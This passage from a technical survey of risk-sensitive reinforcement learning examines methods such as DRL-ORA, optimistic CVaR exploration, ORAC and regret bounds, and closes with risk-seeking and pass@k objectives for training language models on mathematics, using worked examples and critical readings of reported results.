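Later work has applied the bandit to risk levels as well. Wu and colleagues group TOP with a 2024 paper by Wang, Hu and Zhang on risk-seeking exploration and with *Adaptive Risk Tendency in Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning Using Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on avoiding pedestrians. They describe each arm in this approach as a distortion function, so the bandit chooses how the agent weighs the return distribution. The bandit still learns from the change in return between consecutive episodes, so the problem of delayed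 gains remains.

### Judging a level by how much the estimates move

After each episode, a bandit learns only about the risk level it used. DRL-ORA instead computes a loss for every risk level after every step, without using the return.

The method trains an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights. The drone and Knapsack experiments described below used ten networks, and the pole-balancing task used 32. Each network learns a return distribution and outputs the average of that distribution. Where the networks disagree about an action, the agent is uncertain about it. The agent values each action by the CVaR of the ensemble, which is the average of the lowest fraction α of the networks' estimates. With ten networks, α = 0.1 uses only the lowest estimate and α = 1 uses the average of all ten. Wu and colleagues kept α between these limits, so their agent could be neutral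 about its own uncertainty but never optimistic, and it was always neutral about chance because each network output only an average.

For each level, the loss is the change in this value from one step to the next:

loss(α) = |CVaR_α before the step − CVaR_α after the step|

Suppose four networks estimate an action's value at 2, 6, 8 and 8. In one case, the next step changes the estimates to 5, 6, 7 and 8. In another, it changes them to 2, 7, 10 and 11.

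| Risk level α | Value before | Value after, lowest estimate rises | Loss | Value after, other estimates rise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The loss favours α = 1 in the first case. In the second, three networks have raised their estimates of the action, but the loss favours α = 0.25, the level at which this improvement has no effect.

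The agent keeps a separate α for each combination of state and action. At each step it adds up the past losses of every level on a grid and picks the level with the lowest

total past loss − σ · α

where σ is now a random positive number, drawn again each time. This rule is called "follow the perturbed leader". The random term keeps the agent from switching levels at every small change in their ranking.

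It also favours bold levels, because a larger α lowers the total. In the version that Wu and colleagues analyse, σ averages √T, where T is the number of training steps. With 10,000 steps, σ averages 100, so α = 1 has an average advantage of 90 over α = 0.1. The agent regularly chooses a cautious level only when that level's total loss is much lower.

In DRL-ORA, an action that the agent has never tried in a given state has no recorded changes, so every risk level has a loss of zero and α stays at 1. The agent becomes cautious only after its estimates have changed, whereas ARA is most cautious in unfamiliar states.

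### What the regret bound covers

Wu and colleagues prove that DRL-ORA's expected regret grows at most in proportion to √T, where T is the number of training steps. Regret is the total loss at the risk levels the agent chose, minus the total loss at the best single level in hindsight. If training lasts 100 times longer, the bound becomes ten times larger, so the bound on average regret per step falls to a tenth.

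Apart from a term for the grid, the bound has two parts:

1/η + 2ηG²T

In this formula, 1/η is the average of σ, and G limits how quickly the loss can change with α. A larger σ increases the first part because it pushes the agent away from the level with the lowest past loss, and reduces the second part because the agent changes levels less. With η = 1/√T, both parts grow in proportion to √T. If the grid spacing also shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the grid adds at most another term of the same order.

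The theorem concerns the stability of the estimates and does not cover reward. Its comparison with the best risk level in hindsight also uses the estimates the agent actually produced. An agent that had kept α at 0.1 throughout would have taken different actions and collected different data, so its estimates would have changed differently, and the bound doesn't account for this.

Wu and colleagues also describe a "recursive" version that needs less memory, because it compares only the two most recent sets of estimates. Its regret bound grows in proportion to T, so the average excess loss may never shrink.

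### Pole balancing and Knapsack

DRL-ORA outperformed fixed risk levels, TOP, and ART on the pole-balancing task CartPole, with the clearest advantage early in training. ART is an earlier drone-navigation method that adapts the risk level to the spread of low returns.

In the Knapsack task, the agent chooses which of 50 items to pack without exceeding the knapsack's capacity, and earns the value of the items it packs. Nothing in the task is random, so all the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. DRL-ORA again did better than TOP, ART and the best fixed risk level, mainly in the early and middle parts of training. In tests after training, it also earned more than the agents with fixed risk levels.

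The Knapsack experiment included a risk-neutral control agent, with the same kind of ensemble but α fixed at 1. It didn't match DRL-ORA in the early episodes, so the ensemble alone doesn't explain DRL-ORA's advantage. Wu and colleagues credit the adaptive choice of risk level, but a lower fixed α, or one that fell on a preset schedule, might have done just as well.

Wu and colleagues' hand-made CartPole schedule starts cautiously, but the levels DRL-ORA learned did not. When DRL-ORA chose the level, α stayed high throughout CartPole. In Knapsack and drone navigation, it started high and fell once the ensemble's estimates had spread out. Wu and colleagues explain the bold start as a way to learn about the environment. That explanation is closer to the argument for starting boldly than to their hand-made schedule.

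The bold start is weak evidence for either view. DRL-ORA sets every α to 1 before training, and its random term favours high values, so it would probably begin boldly in any task. The hand-made schedule also changed the attitude to a different kind of risk, since it applied CVaR to the return distribution rather than to disagreement within an ensemble.

### Reading the drone results

In the navigation task, a small simulated drone must reach a target six metres away without hitting obstacles, and it sees only part of its surroundings. It gains points for reaching the target and loses points for collisions and for the time it takes. Wu and colleagues trained each method for 1,000 episodes, then tested it over 500 runs at several obstacle densities. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision.

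| Method | 2 obstacles | 6 obstacles | 12 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, α = 0.5 | 88 / 5 | 70 / 15 | 48 / 32 |
| IQN, α = 1 | 88 / 4 | 74 / 10 | 52 / 25 |
| ART | 84 / 9 | 73 / 15 | 54 / 25 |
| TOP | 90 / 1 | 78 / 5 | 60 / 26 |
| DRL-ORA | 92 / 6 | 81 / 13 | 64 / 28 |
| DRL-ORA, recursive | 93 / 5 | 75 / 16 | 54 / 26 |

DRL-ORA had a higher success rate than all the other algorithms with 6 and 12 obstacles, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that it outperformed them, especially with more obstacles. But TOP collided less often than DRL-ORA at every obstacle density, and with 6 obstacles it had fewer than half as many collisions.

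The difference in collisions is also more reliable than the difference in successes. If each figure comes from 500 independent runs, the gap between 64% and 60% success is about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce, while the gap between 13% and 5% collisions is about 4.5. With 12 obstacles, however, the two methods' collision rates are too close to tell apart.

The remaining runs ended in neither success nor a collision, presumably because time ran out. With 6 obstacles, this happened in 17% of TOP's runs and 6% of DRL-ORA's. DRL-ORA therefore had more runs that ended in a success or a collision, and most of the difference was collisions. If a success scores 1, a collision −1 and any other run 0, TOP has the higher total per hundred runs with 2 obstacles (89 against 86) and with 6 (73 against 68), while DRL-ORA has the higher total with 12 (36 against 34). Wu and colleagues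 present their method as suited to safety-critical settings, where a collision may warrant a much larger penalty.

With α fixed at 0.5, the IQN agent collided more often than the risk-neutral one at every density, so training with a lower α did not produce a safer drone.

### Stable estimates and good returns

An agent can have good reason to adjust its caution using a signal other than return, because returns are noisy, arrive once per episode, and may reflect choices made much earlier. Like DRL-ORA, the bias-based method in *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* ignores immediate changes in return, and it did better than TOP's bandit. But that method measures whether the critics' estimates are too high or too low. DRL-ORA measures only whether the estimates change, so it can miss errors in estimates that are stable.

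In the earlier two-armed bandit, for example, the pessimistic agent's estimate of the untried arm is stable by DRL-ORA's measure. Every risk level therefore has a loss of zero, and the loss would not make the agent bolder. If DRL-ORA tried the arm, it would be because its starting value and random term favour α = 1.

When an agent explores, its estimates should change as it learns. A rule that favors the risk level whose estimates change least may therefore discount a discovery, as in the example where three of the four networks raised their estimates. Large changes can also come from unstable training, in which case some caution is useful, but the loss doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

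DRL-ORA's good results could therefore come from its loss or just from the path α took, starting at neutral and falling later. Comparing it with an agent that has the same ensemble but moves α along that path on a simple schedule would help separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

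## Exploring boldly while learning a cautious policy

Two methods let an agent combine caution about random outcomes with optimism about what it doesn't know. One builds the optimism into the return estimates that the agent learns from, while the other uses it only in a separate behaviour policy that collects the data.

### Moving probability out of the lower tail

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, wanted an agent to find a policy with a good CVaR from as little experience as possible. Their method takes the estimated return distribution of an action and makes it more favourable the less often the agent has tried that action. If F(x) is the estimated probability that the return is at most x, the method replaces it with

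max(F(x) − c/√n, 0)

for every x below the highest possible return. Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and c sets the strength of the optimism. The subtraction takes a probability of c/√n away from the worst returns and gives it to the best possible one. The agent then ranks actions by the CVaR of the altered distribution.

In the earlier bandit, an agent with α = 0.8 always took the safe payoff of 0.5 and never tried the unknown arm, although that arm was better by the agent's own standard. With this method and c = 1, an untried arm has the highest possible value, so the agent tries it. If the first try is a loss, the value stays at 1. A second loss lowers it to 0.63, and a third lowers it to 0.47, below the safe payoff, so the agent stops trying the arm. The probability of losing all three first tries is 0.027. Later runs of losses can also make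 the agent stop, but they rarely do.

The agent remains cautious about chance, so at α = 0.5 it would prefer the safe arm if it knew the odds. If 30% of its tries of the unknown arm lose, it stops choosing that arm after about 400 tries, when the optimism has shrunk to 5 percentage points.

Keramati and colleagues' agent learns from the same optimistic estimates that it acts on, so it has no separate behaviour policy. Its policy becomes properly cautious only as the counts rise and the optimism fades. In longer tasks, the optimism also passes back from later steps to earlier ones, so an action looks better if it leads to states the agent has rarely visited. Exact counts are useless when states are continuous, so the method then estimates n from a model of which states and actions the agent has seen.

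The proofs use an inequality that limits how far an estimated distribution is likely to be from the true one. After 100 independent samples, for example, the two differ by at most about 0.14 at every x, with 95% probability. Keramati and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge for a fixed policy in a task with finitely many states. If c is large enough, the resulting CVaR is also very likely to be at least as high as the true one at all risk levels simultaneously. But they don't prove convergence for an agent that keeps changing its policy, or show how much data it needs.

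Their first experiment shows why undirected exploration can fail. At each of 25 steps, the agent either replaces a machine, which ends the episode, or keeps it and moves on. Replacement costs about 23 at the start and 10 at the end. Keeping the machine at the last step costs only 8 on average, but the cost varies widely. The best policy at α = 0.25 is therefore to keep the machine until the last step and then replace it. An agent that chose at random would reach that step about once in 17 million episodes. The optimistic agent quickly reached the best possible CVaR, well ahead of an agent that used the same algorithm but explored through occasional random actions instead.

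The optimistic agent also learned faster in simulators of HIV treatment and type 1 diabetes. For diabetes, Keramati and colleagues tuned the methods on one virtual patient and tested them on three others. With random exploration, 11.2%, 2.3% and 3.3% of training episodes for those three patients led to a severe medical condition, compared with 4.2%, 1.4% and 1.7% with optimism. The optimistic agent probably did better because it found a safe policy sooner, since nothing in the method avoids harm during training. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for settings where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

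### A separate policy for exploring

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) separates the policy that explores from the target policy, which is the one being learned. Its method, ORAC, is for tasks in which the agent earns rewards but also incurs costs, such as collisions. The target policy should maximize expected reward while keeping the CVaR of its costs, the average of the highest fraction α of them, below a limit.

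ORAC builds on WCSAC, an algorithm that trains a policy to maximise reward minus λ times the tail cost. The weight λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. WCSAC explores by drawing actions from a bell curve centred on the action it currently prefers, so it is as likely to deviate in an unpromising direction as in a promising one. ORAC trains the target policy in the same way and only moves the centre of that curve while the agent collects data.

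To decide where to move it, ORAC first computes an optimistic estimate of the reward. Like TOP, ORAC adds a multiple of two critics' disagreement to their average, but ORAC's multiple is positive, usually 4.

ORAC trains several cost critics, each of which learns a whole distribution of costs. At each quantile, it subtracts a multiple of the critics' disagreement from their average, then averages the results over the highest fraction α of quantiles. The resulting cost estimate is optimistic where the critics disagree, but it is still based on an action's worst outcomes.

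ORAC then adjusts the weight on cost:

weight = max(0, λ − (limit − optimistic tail cost))

With λ = 2 and a limit of 5, an optimistic tail cost of 4 reduces the weight to 1, so the agent favours reward more. A tail cost of 8 raises the weight to 5, so the agent favours safety more. Because the formula subtracts a cost from a weight, the units used for cost affect how much the weight changes.

Finally, ORAC shifts the centre of the curve in the direction that most improves optimistic reward minus weighted tail cost. The setting δ limits the size of the shift. It falls linearly from 4.0 at the start of training to 0 by the end, when the behaviour policy and the target policy are the same. ORAC stores every step the agent takes, and WCSAC's usual updates train the cautious target policy on this stored experience.

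### ORAC in the maze

McCarthy and colleagues adapted the Guarded Maze so that the guard imposes a cost instead of reducing the reward. The short route costs 20 if the guard is there and 2 if not, and the long route always costs 4. The cost limit is 5, with α = 0.05. The guard is there with probability 0.15, so the short route costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit, but 20 in the worst 5% of episodes, which is over it. A risk-neutral agent should therefore take the short route and a cautious one the long route.

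| Guard probability | Runs that found the long route, WCSAC | Same, ORAC | Average steps needed, WCSAC | Same, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60% | 100% | 308,000 | 230,000 |
| 0.10 | 30% | 80% | 425,000 | 263,000 |

When WCSAC failed, it took neither route to the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to overestimates of the long route's cost, which kept the agent from exploring that route. WCSAC applies CVaR only to costs and learns about reward from all its episodes, so this failure differs from blindness to success, and more exploration can help.

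ORAC's main benefit was that it failed less often than WCSAC. With ten runs per setting the percentages are rough, but ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs overall and WCSAC in 9, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The evidence that ORAC was faster is weaker, because McCarthy and colleagues counted each failed run as 500,000 steps. Among successful runs, WCSAC averaged about 180,000 steps at a guard probability of 0.15, fewer than ORAC's 230,000. At 0.10, WCSAC averaged about 250,000 and ORAC about 204,000.

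In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner of the maze and didn't explore the long route enough, so McCarthy and colleagues put a 1-point bonus in that corner. They don't report success rates without the bonus, so it isn't clear that optimism alone would have been enough.

### Larger tasks and safety during training

The gains were smaller in Safety-Gymnasium, where a simulated robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. The cost limit was 10. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the tail cost measured at the α used in training.

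| Task and risk level | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Tail cost, WCSAC | Tail cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Goal, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Button, α = 0.5 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Button, α = 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC in three of the four settings. It also stayed within the limit in three settings, while WCSAC stayed within it in one. But these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the last row, for instance, the standard deviation of the reward was more than 3 for both methods.

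The results also depend on how optimistic ORAC is. McCarthy and colleagues tried five combinations of the two optimism multipliers in the button task at α = 0.5. Only the combination used in the main experiments kept the tail cost below 10, and two of the others had a higher tail cost than WCSAC. The alternatives had only four runs each, so some of these differences may be noise. A designer would still have to find good multipliers for each task, much as they would have to find a good fixed risk level.

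In CityLearn, the agent controls a building's temperature and battery, and faces random power cuts it can't prevent. At α = 0.05, ORAC's average reward was −1,299, compared with −1,418 for WCSAC and −606 for a risk-neutral agent. Optimism therefore recovered about 15% of the reward that WCSAC gave up for safety. Both cautious agents had a tail cost of about 700, below the limit of 720, while the risk-neutral agent's was 861. ORAC violated the temperature limits during power cuts less often than either of the other agents.

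ORAC aims for a target policy that is safe at deployment, but it doesn't guarantee safety during training. The behaviour policy may break the limit whenever its optimistic estimate of the cost is wrong. This didn't always raise costs during training; in the goal task, ORAC had lower costs than WCSAC early on. McCarthy and colleagues want future versions to switch between optimism and caution depending on whether the agent is meeting its limits.

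### What caution costs in data

Even an agent that explores well needs more data for a cautious objective than for a risk-neutral one. Theorists measure this with regret, which here means the CVaR of the best policy minus the CVaR of the policy the agent used, summed over all episodes.

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove that in the hardest tasks no algorithm can keep its expected regret below the order of

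√(S·A·K/α)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes, and returns lie between 0 and 1. The average regret per episode then falls in proportion to √(S·A/(α·K)). Reaching a given average at α = 0.05 therefore takes 20 times as many episodes as at α = 1. The reason is intuitive, since 1,000 episodes contain only 50 from the worst 5%.

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that explores optimistically. It lowers its estimate of how far returns fall short of a threshold, more so for actions with little data. They show that its regret matches the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors, if returns vary continuously. Without that assumption, their bound grows with 1/α instead of 1/√α, so the same guarantee requires 400 times as many episodes at α = 0.05 as at α = 1. They report that their bounds improve on earlier ones, including one for a broad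 class of risk measures in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

The continuity assumption fails in tasks such as the original Guarded Maze. The preprint *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) proves that the same algorithm achieves the better rate without this assumption. The algorithm applies the earlier threshold formula for CVaR to its own estimates and picks the threshold that gives the highest value. Because returns are never negative, a threshold of 0 always gives 0. The chosen threshold must therefore give at least 0, which means the estimated average shortfall is at most α. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is never larger than its average, so the variance of the shortfall is at most α plus the estimation error. The earlier analysis could only bound this variance by 1, so at α = 0.05 the new argument reduces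 the main term of the regret bound by a factor of about 4.5.

That term describes learning only in very long runs, because Chen's bound has two other terms that still grow with 1/α. For a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, at α = 0.05, the main term becomes the largest only after about 6.4 billion episodes, ignoring logarithms. The algorithm may learn well long before then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the factor of 20 in shorter runs.

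For the entropic measure, the known guarantees can be much worse. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, analyse two algorithms that also explore optimistically. Both regret bounds contain the factor

(exp(3u) − 1)/u, with u = |k|·H²

where k is the entropic risk parameter and H is the number of steps per episode, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The rest of each bound grows with the square root of the total number of steps. The factor approaches 3 as k approaches 0. The table compares it with that neutral value for episodes of 10 steps.

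| k | Regret bound, relative to neutral | Episodes for the same guaranteed average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.01 | 6.4 times | 40 times |
| 0.02 | 67 times | 4,500 times |
| 0.05 | 218,000 times | 47 billion times |

An agent with k = 0.05 is only mildly cautious. It values a gamble with equal chances of a total return of 0 or 10 at 4.4, while a neutral agent values it at 5. Under CVaR at α = 0.05, the same gamble is worth 0, yet the main regret term implies a need for only 20 times the data.

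Fei and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, it must also include a factor exponential in |k| and H. But exponential growth can be slower than in the table, and the last row is probably far too pessimistic. At k = 0.05, a return of 0 counts only 1.65 times as heavily as a return of 10. At k = 1 it counts about 22,000 times as heavily, so an outcome that occurs once in 22,000 episodes can matter as much as all the others together. An agent needs a very large number of episodes to learn about such outcomes. CVaR avoids this extreme because it never multiplies an outcome's weight by more than 1/α.

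The factor depends on the size of k but not its sign, so the bound is equally large for a risk-seeking agent. Making the target policy risk-seeking therefore doesn't make it faster to learn.

Dynamic risk measures can also have bounds that grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Ruszczyński and Zhang study a measure that draws N possible next states at each step and applies a risk measure to that small batch, for example by counting only the worst state. For d features describing the states and actions, their regret bound grows with

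d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K

With N = 2, the smallest batch that allows any caution, the factor N^(H−1) is 512 for H = 10 steps and 524,288 for H = 20. The method also needs several sampled next states for the same state and action. A simulator can supply these, but an agent acting in the world normally sees only one.

### Caution about exploration itself

In all these methods, exploration serves another objective, but it can also be an agent's only goal. For example, the agent may try to maximize the entropy of its state visits, a standard score that is highest when it spends equal time in every state. The score can vary between runs of the same policy, which may cover a large area in one run and get stuck in the next.

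*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) applies the entropic measure to scores of this kind. Its framework allows any objective that depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. In the opening example, a robot explores three rooms. It can move safely between the first two, but trying to enter the third may damage it beyond repair and end its exploration.

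A simplified version shows how k affects the decision. The robot scores 0.69 if it divides its time equally between two rooms and 1.10 if it divides it equally between three. An attempt to enter the third room has a 10% chance of stopping the robot for good, which gives a score of 0. The attempt is worth 0.99 on average, so a risk-neutral robot makes it. At k = 5 the attempt is worth only 0.45, so the robot stays in the two safe rooms. The robot stops making the attempt once k rises above about 2.8.

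Santos and colleagues tested their method on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent could get stuck on difficult terrain, with at least 100 runs per setting. They scored each run as a cost, so lower is better. At k = 0.001, the average cost was 0.167 and the worst was 0.93. At k = 1,000, the average rose to 0.30, but the worst fell to 0.48. The cautious agent improved its worst runs by moving to the lower right corner and avoiding difficult terrain altogether, so it explored less of the grid in a typical run.

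The method needs no added penalty for getting stuck, because a stuck agent can't visit anything else. But it plans by simulating many possible futures, so it needs a model that already includes the chance of getting stuck. Its agent is therefore cautious about dangers already in the model, while agents using the methods of Keramati and McCarthy have to learn what the dangers are.

In another task on the same grid, the agent had to match the visits of an example run that covered both kinds of terrain. The most cautious agent almost completely avoided difficult terrain for the first 40 steps and entered it more often afterwards, although its k stayed the same throughout. Santos and colleagues attribute the change to discounting, which makes getting stuck late in an episode matter less than getting stuck early.

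## Risk-seeking objectives in language-model training

Some researchers train language models with a risk-seeking objective because they worry that a model will otherwise keep giving the kinds of answer it already gives most often. They have little reason for caution, since a wrong answer to a practice problem does no damage.

In this setting, the language model is the policy, the problem is the state, and the whole response is a single action. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Each problem is therefore a bandit with an enormous number of arms.

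### One attempt and many attempts

Most of the agents in earlier sections started with little prior training. A language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on a large body of text, so it already gives some responses often and others almost never. Reinforcement learning makes the correct responses it samples more likely, and those are mostly ones it already tended to give.

Researchers track this with two scores. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This k is unrelated to the entropic parameter k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

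*SPS* (2026) defines exploration in language-model training as enlarging the set of problems a model can solve, and measures it by pass@k with a large k. A model that solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time has an average pass@1 of 27.5% and an average pass@32 of about 90%. If training moves the two rates to 95% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises to about 48%, but pass@32 falls to about 52% because the model now almost never solves the second problem.

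The standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. Average pass@1 over six benchmarks rose from 9.9% to 11.8%, while pass@32 fell from 27.9% to 21.0%.

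### The risk-seeking objective

Jiang and colleagues replace the average reward on each problem with

(1/b) · log E[exp(b·r)]

where r is the reward and b sets how risk-seeking the learner is. This is the entropic measure with its parameter set to −b. It approaches the average reward as b goes to 0 and the highest possible reward as b grows.

To train on this objective, the algorithm needs its gradient. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of what is inside it, divided by its value. Inside is an average over responses, whose gradient is E[exp(b·r) · ∇ log π], where π is the model's probability for the response. Each response therefore gets the weight exp(b·r)/(b · E[exp(b·r)]). Subtracting 1/b from every weight leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, and it reduces noise. The result is the response's advantage:

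A = (1/b) · (exp(b·r)/E[exp(b·r)] − 1)

A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. When b is close to 0, exp(b·r) is close to 1 + b·r, so the ratio is close to 1 + b·(r − E[r]) and the advantage becomes r − E[r], the ordinary risk-neutral advantage. The algorithm estimates E from the sampled group, which had 16 responses in these experiments. The rest of GRPO stays the same, except that Jiang and colleagues omit the division by the group's standard deviation from both versions.

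### More weight on hard problems

With rewards of 0 and 1, the new advantage is the ordinary one multiplied by

(exp(b) − 1) / (b · (1 − p + p·exp(b)))

where p is the share of correct responses in the group. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, prove that this holds exactly for every sampled group. At b = 2 the factor is 1.95 for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.47 for one that it solves 90% of the time. A correct response to the hard problem has an advantage of 1.75 instead of 0.9, and a wrong response to the easy one has −0.43 instead of −0.9. The factor is above 1 only for problems with a solve rate below about 34%, so training shifts towards those.

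Increasing b to 8 lowers the hard problem's factor to 1.25 and the easy problem's to 0.14. The hard problem's share of the training signal still grows, because its factor is now 9 times the easy problem's instead of 4.1 times. But the updates become smaller, which can slow learning.

The objective can't help with a problem if every sampled response is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 responses. When one occurs, b = 2 gives it an advantage of 2.14 instead of the risk-neutral 0.94. Risk-seeking training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly, whereas a CVaR learner can discard it.

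### When the second-best answer loses

When rewards can take more than two values, a risk-seeking objective can also change the direction of an update. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) with probability 0.05, a decent answer (0.6) with probability 0.8 and a useless one (0) with probability 0.15. The average reward is 0.53.

| b | Advantage of best answer | Of decent answer | Of useless answer |
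|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.07 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.02 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.23 |
| 8 | 1.39 | −0.06 | −0.12 |

At b = 0 the decent answer is above average, so training reinforces it. The decent answer gains more from the update than the best answer does, because the model gives it so often. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per answer, the best answer becomes less likely. Jiang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever some answer lies between the best and the worst.

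When b is above about 3.2, the decent answer's advantage is negative, because the rare best answer dominates the average of exp(b·r). Jiang and colleagues prove that every answer except the best has a negative advantage whenever b is larger than log(1/π*)/Δ, where π* is the probability of the best answer and Δ is its lead in reward over the second-best. This threshold can be much higher than necessary, and in the example it is 7.5.

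Making b very large is counterproductive because the best answer's advantage can't exceed (1/π* − 1)/b. At b = 40, the advantage has fallen back to about 0.47.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a 100-armed bandit. The best arm gave a reward of 1.0, but the policy started out concentrated on an arm that gave 0.6. Learners with b below 4 stayed at 0.6. Those with b of 4 or more reached 1.0, though the largest values of b slowed learning.

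### Results in mathematics

The main experiments covered five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of training problems (math12k, dapo17k and deepmath103k). The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32, in per cent, over six benchmarks for the settings in which Jiang and colleagues trained four of the Qwen variants described here.

| Model and training set | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking, b = 2 |
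|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, deepmath103k | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, deepmath103k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dapo17k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math12k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math12k | 13.4 / 34.4 | 20.2 / 33.7 | about 22 / 38 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, math12k | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

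Pass@32 rose in every row, and pass@1 rose or stayed about the same. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so solving one more problem raises pass@32 on those by about 3 points. The consistency across models is therefore better evidence than any single gain.

Jiang and colleagues also compared b = 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models. With a higher b, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average training reward grew more slowly. They recommend b = 2 as a compromise. Across five benchmarks, 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to solved up to 40% of the time under the risk-seeking objective, and 3% went the other way. But another 3% went from always solved to solved only most of the time, while 1% went the other way.

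### Training directly on pass@k

Other methods use pass@k as the objective. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mahdavi, Li and colleagues) derives one that emphasises problems with a low success probability p. The gradient of pass@k on a single problem is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), so here too the objective only changes how much each problem counts.

| Objective | Weight at p = 10% | At p = 50% | At p = 90% |
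|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk-seeking, b = 2 | 1.95 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Pass@4 | 2.92 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| Pass@8 | 3.83 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |

The pass@8 objective gives almost no weight to a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, while the risk-seeking objective at b = 2 never weights one problem more than 7.4 times as heavily as another. Jiang and colleagues attribute their better pass@1 to this difference. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with deepmath103k, the method of Mahdavi and colleagues had a lower pass@1 than the risk-seeking objective (26.2% against 28.6%) but a higher pass@32 (51.0% against 48.3%). The risk-seeking objective therefore makes a different compromise between the two scores rather than improving both.

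Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* how pass@k training can lower pass@1. On any single problem, the two objectives push the model in the same direction. But all problems share network weights, so an update that helps with a hard problem may hurt on easy ones, and pass@k training gives hard problems far more influence. In five runs of pass@8 training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points on held-out problems and pass@1 fell by 2.40. The same conflict could arise with a risk-seeking objective, though its milder weighting of problems should make this less likely.

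### Changing the setting during training

Jiang and colleagues kept b constant in all their reported experiments. They also tried gradually lowering b from a high value, switching to the average reward after an initial phase, and using a larger b for harder problems. None of these gave a better pass@1 than a constant b of 2. They call finding a good strategy for varying b an open problem.

One possible reason is that a constant b already adapts to each problem. As the model's solve rate on a problem rises from 10% to 90%, the factor falls from 1.95 to 0.47. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes this kind of adaptation further by weighting each problem according to how its solve rate ranks among all the others at that point in training.

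There is little published evidence on lowering risk-seeking during training. The closest positive result is from Walder and Karkhanis (2025), who report in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that annealing k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Their approach performed poorly in a comparison by Jiang and colleagues, who fixed k at 4 and attribute the poor performance to advantage estimates that were never negative. There is also evidence for the opposite order. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that pass@k training after pass@1 training raised pass@k without lowering pass@1.

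Most work from 2026 does not vary b over the course of training. Yu and colleagues, for example, vary it within each response, using the same schedule throughout training. They train diffusion language models, which start from a block of masked words or word fragments and fill in several at a time. In their 4-billion-parameter model, b falls from 1.5 when a block is fully masked towards 0.75 as the block fills up, then returns to 1.5 for the next block.

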